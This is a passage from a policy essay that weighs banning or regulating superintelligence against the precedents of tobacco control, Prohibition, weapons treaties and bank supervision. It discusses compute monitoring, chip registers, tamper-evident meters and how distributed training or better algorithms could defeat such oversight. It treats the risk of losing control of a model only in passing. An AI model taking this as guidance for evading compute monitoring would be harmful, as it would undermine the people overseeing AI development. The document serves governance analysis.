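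Smoking still killed 17.7 million Americans over the same period, so tobacco control prevented about 31% of the smoking deaths that would otherwise have occurred. That share rose from 11% in the first decade to 48% between 2004 and 2012, as Holford explained in the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general’s tobacco warning 50 years ago*. It started low partly because lung cancer takes decades to develop, so quitting in 1965 might have prevented a death in 1990.

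The estimate is conservative in some ways, since it leaves out deaths from second-hand smoke and, according to the medical news service 2 Minute Medicine, relies on risk figures from 1999 that were too low. But it does not isolate the effect of the law. In The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014), Kenneth Warner, one of Holford's co-authors, defines tobacco control as all private, voluntary and public efforts against smoking. This would include a man who quit after reading about the Surgeon General's report, although no law had affected him. *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates* (van Meijgaard and Fielding, 2012) uses another model and attributes at most 14% of the gain in American life expectancy since 1960 to tobacco control. Holford and colleagues put the share at about 30%, but only for life expectancy from age 40.

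Holford and colleagues compared tobacco control only with doing nothing, which is a bigger limitation for anyone choosing between regulation and prohibition. Their figures are good evidence that rules and persuasion are better than inaction, but they don't show whether a ban would have saved more people.

Taxes seem to have done more to reduce smoking than any other legal measure. Economists usually find that in rich countries a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts consumption by about 4%. Between 2007 and 2014, 88 countries adopted at least one of the World Health Organization's recommended measures at full strength, which is projected to prevent almost 22 million deaths. Higher taxes account for about 7.0 million of these, smoke-free laws for 5.4 million, large picture warnings for 4.1 million, complete marketing bans for 3.8 million and help with quitting for 1.5 million. The ranking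 depends partly on which countries adopted which measure.

Weak versions of these policies did much less. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries in *The Effect of Tobacco Advertising Bans on Tobacco Consumption* (2000). Comprehensive advertising bans reduced smoking, but partial ones had little or no effect, because companies could move their spending to media the ban didn't cover.

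Some tobacco regulations ban particular sales. A minimum age, for example, prohibits sales to everyone below it. Tam, Crippen and colleagues (2024), in *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State*, estimate that American laws setting the age at 21 could prevent up to 526,000 premature deaths by 2100 if officials fully enforced them.

### Fifty-nine years from evidence to federal law

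Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study of smoking and lung cancer in 1950. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* (Zoorob, Levine and Hennekens, 2021) credits them with first quantifying the link between the two. The 1950 study compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 similar patients who had other illnesses. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. An American study also linked smoking to lung cancer that year.

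In December 1953, cigarette company executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to organise their response. They decided to call for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). In 1954 they published a "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, promising a research committee led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" (Quartz). A 1969 internal memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contained the more candid line "Doubt is our product". Between 1950 and 1963, American consumption continued to rise, from about 3,500 cigarettes per adult to more than 4,300.

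The law moved slowly even after the Surgeon General endorsed the evidence. Packets carried a mild warning from 1966, and cigarette advertisements left American television and radio in 1971. According to *Stuck in Neutral*, a review of state tobacco laws, no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law in 2000, and 26 did by the end of 2014. The FDA lacked clear authority over cigarettes until Congress passed a law in 2009. That law also required picture warnings, but the companies sued and kept them off American packets for more than a decade.

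Smokers began suing tobacco companies in the 1950s, but for more than four decades the companies, which could outspend any individual, paid them nothing. State governments had more success, helped by internal documents that whistleblowers had leaked. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing and release internal documents. Lawsuits over AI would probably depend on similar disclosures.

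The FDA's effort to regulate cigarettes also shows how a safety standard can amount to a ban. In 1996 the agency claimed authority over cigarettes under its existing law, which requires drugs and medical devices to be safe. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, reasoning that this standard would force the agency to take cigarettes off the market, which Congress had never intended. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA a looser test, whether a rule is appropriate for protecting public health, and expressly forbade it to ban all cigarettes. Brands already on sale could stay, while new products needed permission. Legislators who wanted to license superintelligence without effectively banning it might likewise have to accept a lower safety standard.

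Supporters of both prohibition and regulation use this history. Miotti discusses tobacco regulation alongside industry lobbying in Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026), a podcast episode. The delay in regulating tobacco helps his case, because strict rules on AI might come too late if companies could hold them off for even a tenth as long. Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* (2026) uses tobacco as a model for restraining technology companies without outlawing their products. It argues that lawsuits, regulation and public campaigns were each insufficient alone but slowly worked in combination. Quartz used the Frank Statement to argue that governments should write the rules for AI instead of leaving them to company ethics boards. The same argument applies to the voluntary accord that technology executives signed at the White House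 in September 2026.

The slow regulation of tobacco is also a problem for people like Ball who want governments to react once the public notices a harm. By 1964 the evidence on smoking was far stronger than any evidence about the risks of superintelligence is today, yet Congress took another 45 years to pass a comprehensive tobacco law.

It is less clear that AI companies behave like tobacco companies. Researchers from Edinburgh and three other universities analysed 100 news stories about four AI events between 2023 and 2025, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate influence over policy, according to Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’*. This is good evidence that the companies try to shape policy, but a count of news reports can't show how often they succeed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* says that most computer science academics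 have worked for large technology companies or taken their money, much as the tobacco industry paid for health research.

But tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas Amodei and Altman say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Kayser-Bril sees this as a different strategy, of flooding public debate with future risks. Even if he is right about their motives, a company that warns of disaster gives officials a reason to act, which the cigarette companies never did. Scientists with no stake in the industry also disagree about whether people can control superintelligence, so no one has needed to manufacture that doubt.

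### Bans on alcohol and cigarettes

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Nobody kept sales figures for the illegal trade, so in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used four other measures to estimate how much people drank: deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They based their estimates on how each measure had changed with drinking in years with reliable consumption figures.

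Miron and Zwiebel found that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed within several years to 60–70%. It was almost the same just after repeal, and took about another decade to return to its original level. Each measure behind these estimates has faults. Cirrhosis develops slowly, for example, and arrests depend on how the police behave. But if the estimates are roughly right, Prohibition reduced drinking by about a third even in its later years, which is more than its reputation suggests. It also enriched organised crime, and Miron and Zwiebel concluded that the law deterred drinkers mainly by raising the price, which a tax could also have done.

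American smoking has fallen by nearly three-quarters since 1965. Prohibition cut drinking by almost as much in its first years, but drinking then rose again, reversing about half of the drop. Tobacco control took more than fifty years to achieve its reduction, which has lasted. Alcohol and tobacco are different enough that this comparison is only suggestive.

South Africa banned tobacco sales from 27 March to 17 August 2020 as part of its Covid-19 response. *The Temporary Ban on Tobacco Sales in South Africa* (Samantha Filby, Kirsten van der Zee and Corné van Walbeek, 2021) reports on an online survey of more than 23,000 smokers carried out that June. About 9% had quit. Among those who still smoked, 93% had bought cigarettes despite the ban, and the average price had risen by about 250%. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. If the 9% never went back to smoking,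 the ban did quite well for a policy about ten weeks old. But South Africa already had a large illicit cigarette trade, which only had to expand, and a short emergency ban is a poor guide to the effects of a permanent one.

Bhutan's ban lasted much longer. The country outlawed tobacco sales in December 2004 but let people import small amounts for their own use if they paid a heavy duty. A 2010 law added prison terms, and the next year a court sentenced a young monk to three years for carrying a few dollars' worth of chewing tobacco. Parliament softened the law after a public outcry. Smuggling from India continued, and in the 2013 Global Youth Tobacco Survey 30% of pupils aged 13 to 15 said they used tobacco. When the pandemic closed the border in 2020, the government allowed sales again, partly because it feared that smugglers would bring in the virus. Parliament made the change permanent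 in 2021.

### Britain's generational ban

The United Kingdom is about to try a ban that avoids some of these problems. The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even once they are adults (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024, updated November 2026). Everyone older can keep buying cigarettes for life. The ban covers sales, not smoking itself, and adults of any age can still buy vapes, which gives them a legal source of nicotine. Local officials can prosecute shops or issue fixed penalties, which are £200 in England and Wales (Lewis Silkin, *Under-18 Sales Ban Extended To Nicotine Products And All Vapes*, 2026).

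ASH cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2% in 2023 to effectively zero by 2050, and that the policy will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. Black-market sales could make the results worse, and no country has yet had such a ban for long. Aktuálně.cz's *Dospělost už nestačí* reports that New Zealand passed one at the end of 2022 but repealed it in 2024, before it took effect. The Maldives adopted one in 2025, and Ireland is considering one, according to The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026). An investigation listed in The Examination's *Big tobacco* found that tobacco companies opposed the British plan with legal threats and lobbying.

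Britain is banning tobacco sales to a new generation only after decades of regulation have reduced smoking to about a tenth of adults. Millions of addicted smokers would have opposed a ban in 1950, when most British men smoked. Regulation made prohibition practicable in this case, so a government does not always have to choose permanently between the two.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can learn from the Act, which doesn't take cigarettes away from anyone who already buys them legally. A ban on superintelligence would likewise take nothing away from current users, because there are none yet. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is similar in that it would leave existing models alone. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid possessing systems with traits that current models arguably have. That is more like confiscating cigarettes from people who already smoke, and would probably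 meet more resistance.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tobacco regulators could learn from experience because smoking kills often and doctors can count the deaths. Doll and Hill needed fewer than 1,500 patients to find the link with lung cancer, and officials could judge each later measure by whether people smoked less. Governments can learn in the same way about common harms from AI, such as fraud and hacking, but loss of control over a superintelligence might happen only once. Preventing 31% of smoking deaths over half a century was a great achievement in public health, but a policy that removed 31% of a 10% risk of extinction would still leave a risk of 6.9%.

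Cigarettes also changed slowly, so a rule that arrived decades late still fitted the product. When companies did change them, they exploited a weakness in the official test. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a machine that smoked cigarettes in a standard way. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters, which diluted the smoke that reached the machine, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled more deeply. "Light" cigarettes therefore measured low in tar but were about as deadly as ordinary ones. The commission did not withdraw its guidance on the test until 2008. Tests of AI could fail in a similar way, and regulators might have much less than forty years to correct them.

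The illegal trade in alcohol and cigarettes, like the drug trade, is a poor guide to enforcing a ban on frontier AI, because frontier AI would be easier to police. England has 4.8 million smokers, and anyone with a van can supply some of them, whereas frontier AI depends on a few suppliers. In Persuasion, Miotti points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. He adds that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

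That advantage may be temporary, though. Miotti himself expects that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Bhutan's experience is also relevant to a country that bans AI on its own, because Bhutan could police its own shops but not India's.

The benefits also differ greatly. Three-quarters of smokers say they wish they had never started, according to *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), a British government announcement, so a ban on cigarettes gives up far less than a ban on advanced AI in general would. Supporters of regulation might add that governments that tolerate a product that kills about 480,000 Americans a year and does little good should not outlaw one that could do a great deal of good. But governments kept cigarettes legal because they faced a rich industry and millions of addicted voters, earned a lot from tobacco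 taxes, and remembered Prohibition, not because they had weighed the deaths against the benefits. The fact that cigarettes are still legal is therefore poor evidence that regulating them was the best policy.

Most of the people cigarettes kill are adults who bought them, which is a traditional reason for leaving cigarettes on sale. But many governments banned smoking on aircraft and in offices and bars, where smoke threatened people who had not chosen the risk. Those bans are a closer precedent for AI than the continued sale of cigarettes, because people outside an AI company do not choose the risk that it will lose control of a model. However, governments introduced the bans only after researchers had measured the harm to bystanders.

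## Arms: which weapons bans and controls have held

Weapons, like second-hand smoke, harm people who never chose the risk, and governments license some of them and prohibit others. An American gun dealer needs a federal licence, and a company selling missiles abroad needs an export licence. Officials can refuse export licences, but these are a weak restraint when the government issuing them wants the sale. American federal law also bars civilians from owning machine guns made after May 1986, though people with older registered ones could keep them, much as Britain is letting existing smokers go on buying cigarettes. Supporters of regulation and of prohibition can therefore both cite arms, and how well either precedent applies to AI depends largely on which weapon AI resembles.

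National laws can't bind a foreign government, so the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are a better guide to whether countries could restrain AI together.

### Three treaties

| Treaty | What it forbids | How members check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Making or keeping biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
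| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Inspectors visit military and industrial sites | Members destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all members except five | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, four of them outside the treaty |

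Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped draft the convention, yet its secret programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

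The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The ban seems to have worked best on governments that did not much want the weapons. Diplomats later tried to add inspections, but the American drug industry lobbied against them in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The American government rejected the proposed inspections in 2001. AI companies also have valuable secrets and would probably fight inspections in the same way.

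Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents under the supervision of its permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. This is the best evidence that a worldwide ban can remove weapons that already exist. It helped that armies had come to doubt how useful poison gas was against a well-equipped enemy, whereas few governments have similar doubts about AI.

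Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon but does not require countries to declare their stocks, because the gas has so many ordinary uses. Inspectors did their job fairly well, establishing what had happened and who was responsible. But Russia protected its ally in the Security Council, and the Syrian government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in 2024.

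The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, but they promised to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They also accepted safeguards, under which the IAEA keeps accounts of their nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that none is missing.

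President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s while a member, after which the IAEA obtained wider powers to look for undeclared work. Koonin argues that the treaty succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular countries. Pressure mattered, but most members never tried to build a bomb.

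The division between nuclear and non-nuclear states has lasted for more than fifty years, and many governments resent it. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed country has joined. A ban on superintelligence that the United States and China did not join would have much the same defect.

### Why rivals refuse inspections

Arms races waste money that both sides could spend on something else, yet rivals seldom agree to stop. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. The paper argues that inspections are also dangerous, because a visit thorough enough to reassure one side may show it how to attack the other.

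Their mathematical model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to prevent this. With no inspectors, only spies and satellites, a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what a state that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. S is the value of avoiding an arms race or a war, which limits how much the rival can offer in return for compliance. λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. W is what the state could get from a conflict once it had the weapon, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ is below one because future gains are worth less than present ones.

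Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, W − V is 60, k is 1, λ is 10% and δ is 0.99. The deal holds only if the rival would detect an unfinished effort at least 44% of the time. If W − V is 30 instead, a detection rate of 11% is enough. A deal over a weapon that would give a decisive advantage therefore needs much better monitoring than a deal over one that would give a small advantage.

Inspectors can raise the chance of detecting violations when spies can't. But they may also learn where a country keeps its other weapons, or how few it has, which improves its rival's chances in a war. If the rival gains too much of an advantage, it will break the deal itself. In some cases, any inspection thorough enough for one side is too dangerous for the other.

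Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspecting the office and his palaces would have revealed how to reach him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

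Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and a spy near a shipyard could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out.

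These cases fit the theory well, and Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The model explains Syria less well, because it assumes that a rival who catches a cheat will respond. Good monitoring also can't save a treaty its members no longer want. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned agreements that had made relations between Russia and the West more predictable, including the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, which had allowed intrusive inspections. In 2023 Russia also suspended its part in the information exchange under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

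Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to a summary from New Books Network.

### Where AI falls among other technologies

Nuclear inspections are intrusive, yet most countries accept them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain this by how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use it. They examined 24 technologies, from railcars to cyber weapons.

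| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

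The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are isolated, and inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. They accepted inspections anyway, partly because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it knew West Germany was not building a bomb.

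Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the table's bottom right-hand corner, which they call the "dead zone", and expect efforts to control it to fail. Nobody can tell from outside whether a system plans deliveries or air strikes, and inspecting its code might reveal secrets about every weapon and product that uses it. They suggest that governments limit what countries do with AI rather than what they possess, but admit that other countries could then respond only after the damage was done.

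That pessimism is justified for a treaty on military AI, but less so for a ban on very large training runs. Such a ban would cover civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would have to measure how much computation a project used, which is closer to counting battleships. The second obstacle remains, because those data centres may also do secret work for banks, armies and spies.

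### Chips compared with uranium

Belfield thinks governments can monitor frontier training much as they monitor uranium enrichment, because both need a scarce input and a large facility that uses a lot of electricity. In 2024 he projected that by 2030 the largest training run might use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. He also found fewer suppliers to watch in AI chipmaking than in the nuclear industry. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control have between 6 and 59 each.

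His plan would regulate AI rather than ban it. An international agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote beneficial uses, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. A Secure Chips Agreement would forbid members to sell large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not approved. Chips go out of date so quickly that a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agency for long. Regulators could start with a register of chips, which would need reports from as few as six companies.

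Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this scheme would divide the world in two. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China. It might stop other countries from becoming havens for careless developers, but it would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other, which is the main purpose of a treaty between rivals. He concedes that the plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms or widely dispersed training made huge data centres unnecessary.

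Koonin says there can be no IAEA for AI because inspectors would have nothing comparable to inspect. Nuclear weapons programmes need special materials and leave traces that satellites and seismometers can pick up. A data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He thinks AI is even harder to detect than biological weapons, whose makers may have to order suspicious DNA, run animal trials or vaccinate their own population.

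A developer might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a handful can run it, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but nobody could prove to a rival that every copy of a dangerous model was gone. Controls on AI would therefore have to work before training finishes.

Koonin overstates his case on frontier training. His example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented machines, which is well short of the frontier. Researchers have also built software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. But the operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people trying to deceive it. The result suggests that a regulator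 could monitor law-abiding companies, but it is much weaker evidence that one government could monitor another.

### What inspectors could use now

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they were to working. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, measurements of electricity use, visits to data centres, and export controls. A chip register and location checks could follow soon. For these checks, trusted computers would send a chip a signal and time the reply, which can't travel faster than light. By one estimate, this would cost under $1 million over several years.

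The tools that a treaty between rivals needs most are the least developed. They include tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's computations, mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip used without permission. Ansari cites an estimate that meters and similar devices would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034.

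By then they might be useless. Ansari estimates that the opportunity could close between 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to spread training over many sites. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on computation, perhaps much faster than the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes four years, but the highest estimate Barnett cites implies just over one.

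These dates are rough, since they come from one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. The ratings still give some support to regulating at home first, because a national regulator can make do with records, visits and the threat of fines, while a treaty with a hostile power needs equipment that nobody has built. Ansari recommends this order and says that nuclear control developed similarly, from agreements between the superpowers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but countries signed that treaty in 1968, four years before the superpowers first limited their missiles.

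Ansari borrows the IAEA's standard that tampering should leave evidence inspectors can find later, so the equipment would not need to be unbreakable. This is sensible because even a powerful government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one without leaving a trace. But Syria's case shows that finding the evidence may not be enough.

### Military data centres

The inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe would be worst in military data centres. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty on superintelligence, warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors into them. Like Saddam's security office, such a site could contain both what a treaty forbids and the secrets the state most needs to keep. Barnett adds that a government with no secret AI programme would struggle to prove it to a rival.

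A meter that reports how much computation a chip has done, but not what it computed, could improve monitoring without exposing secrets if both sides trusted it. The trade-off between monitoring and secrecy would then largely disappear. This is a strong reason to fund the research now, whether the eventual aim is a ban or a licensing system.

As a cruder last resort, Barnett suggests that governments could switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Inspectors would learn very little from an idle chip, but the owners would lose the use of their existing AI models, which the draft treaty would let them keep. The strictest rule may therefore be the easiest to verify, because inspectors can check that a building has no power more easily than they can check that its owner is training models responsibly.

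Whether a treaty could hold also depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a deal is harder to sustain when the gain from cheating is large. A government will see an enormous gain if it expects superintelligence to give it command of the world, but hardly any if it expects to lose control of the system. In the second case, even mediocre monitoring might support a treaty. Research that settled how controllable these systems are could therefore help verification as much as better meters would.

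### The limits of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. The comparison supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because serious people once made similar ones.

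In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. According to one work in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. If that is right, a treaty on AI may have to wait until neither the United States nor China expects to win outright. The Soviet rejection also suggests that China would reject any agreement that froze an American lead.

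Hatz looked for works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so unsurprisingly most of them found that history useful. Her review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether their advice is right. She also reports the main objections to copying the IAEA: private companies lead AI development, software changes quickly, and governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

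Nobody can know how many countries would have built nuclear bombs without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because there has been only one nuclear age to study. The nuclear precedent shows that rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspections, but not how likely they would be to accept them for AI.

### International declarations of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, a military use of AI, for more than a decade. These weapons process sensor data to select and attack targets without human input. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. Before a November 2026 conference in Geneva, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to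 Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

On 21 November the conference gave government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, since 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

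Even a binding agreement on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce. Examining a wrecked drone may not reveal whether a person or a program chose its target. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly. Outsiders might discover some breaches of such a ban from what the weapons did on a battlefield, but only after people had died.

Other declarations have gone beyond weapons. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In June, a Financial Times column, republished in The Irish Times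 as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, had argued for a disarmament treaty between the United States and China but predicted that attempts to regulate AI would probably fail.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He had previously wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but governments did not start formal negotiations on one. Nuclear controls took much longer than a year to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957, and according to Belfield its members took another thirteen years to settle the model agreement that its inspections are based on.

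## Finance: whether supervision prevents crises

The officials who examine a large American bank may work on it full-time for years, unlike nuclear inspectors, who visit a plant and leave. This continuing oversight of a financial firm's soundness, with power to order changes before the firm fails, is called prudential supervision. Several people want something similar for AI, including Amodei, who took his idea of embedded evaluators from it. Closely supervised banks seem to take fewer bad risks, but supervisors missed or tolerated the weaknesses behind the 2008 crisis and three large bank failures in 2023.

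### How governments regulate a bank

A bank in the United States needs a charter, a licence to take deposits and lend, before it can open. In practice it also needs federal deposit insurance, and it relies on the central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), for emergency loans.

The bank then has to fund part of its business with capital, which is its owners' money rather than borrowed money. Capital is the amount by which the bank's assets exceed its debts, not cash in a vault, so it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose two banks each have assets of 100, mostly loans, and each bank's borrowers fail to repay 6.

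| | Bank with capital of 4 | Bank with capital of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the loss | 100 | 100 |
| Debts to depositors and lenders | 96 | 88 |
| Assets after the loss | 94 | 94 |
| Capital left | −2 | 6 |

The first bank owes more than it owns and fails. The second survives but loses half its capital, and two more losses of that size would make it fail too.

Regulators require more capital for riskier assets. Under the rules before 2008, an American bank generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary company, but only $1.60 for every $100 it held in mortgage securities with the top rating, AAA.

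The largest banks face regular stress tests, which estimate how much capital they would have left after a severe recession. Examiners based at these banks read internal documents, question managers and check how carefully the banks lend. Regulators rate each bank, usually once a year, and a poor rating raises what it pays for deposit insurance.

When examiners find a problem, they usually start with a written notice. If the bank does nothing, regulators can delay a merger, order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. As a bank's capital falls, the law requires regulators to take increasingly severe measures. As a last resort they close the bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pays the insured depositors and sells what is left. The biggest banks have to plan for their own closure.

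According to Tarullo's 2026 paper *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the first federal examiners could do little to a reckless bank except close it, and only if it had also broken a specific law. Closing a bank deprived a town of credit, so examiners often held back. Congress later gave regulators milder powers, allowing them to order banks to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and to impose fines in 1978. An AI regulator whose main power was to halt a company's development would probably also hesitate to use it except in an emergency.

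### The crisis of 2008

In the years before 2008, banks bought large amounts of AAA-rated securities made from risky mortgages. Regulators and investors treated everything with that rating as similarly safe, from company debt to repackaged slices of mortgage deals, and the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that this hid the build-up of risk. Banks held only 1.6 of capital for every 100 of these securities, so a 2% fall in their value was enough to wipe it out. The rules had also made the securities cheaper for banks to hold than ordinary loans, which encouraged the buying that caused the trouble.

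Supervisors saw some of the danger. In January 2006 the federal banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and at a hearing that September members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would harm economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on commercial property. Timothy Long, a senior federal bank examiner, said afterwards that in a boom it was hard "to take an aggressive supervisory approach and tell people to stop lending".

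The United States lost nearly 9 million jobs and $17 trillion in household wealth in the crisis, according to Barr (2025), in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*. The Treasury put more than $200 billion of public money into hundreds of banks to keep them going. Tarullo reports a fair amount of agreement that weak and outdated rules were more to blame than weak supervision, although both contributed.

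### Whether the reforms worked

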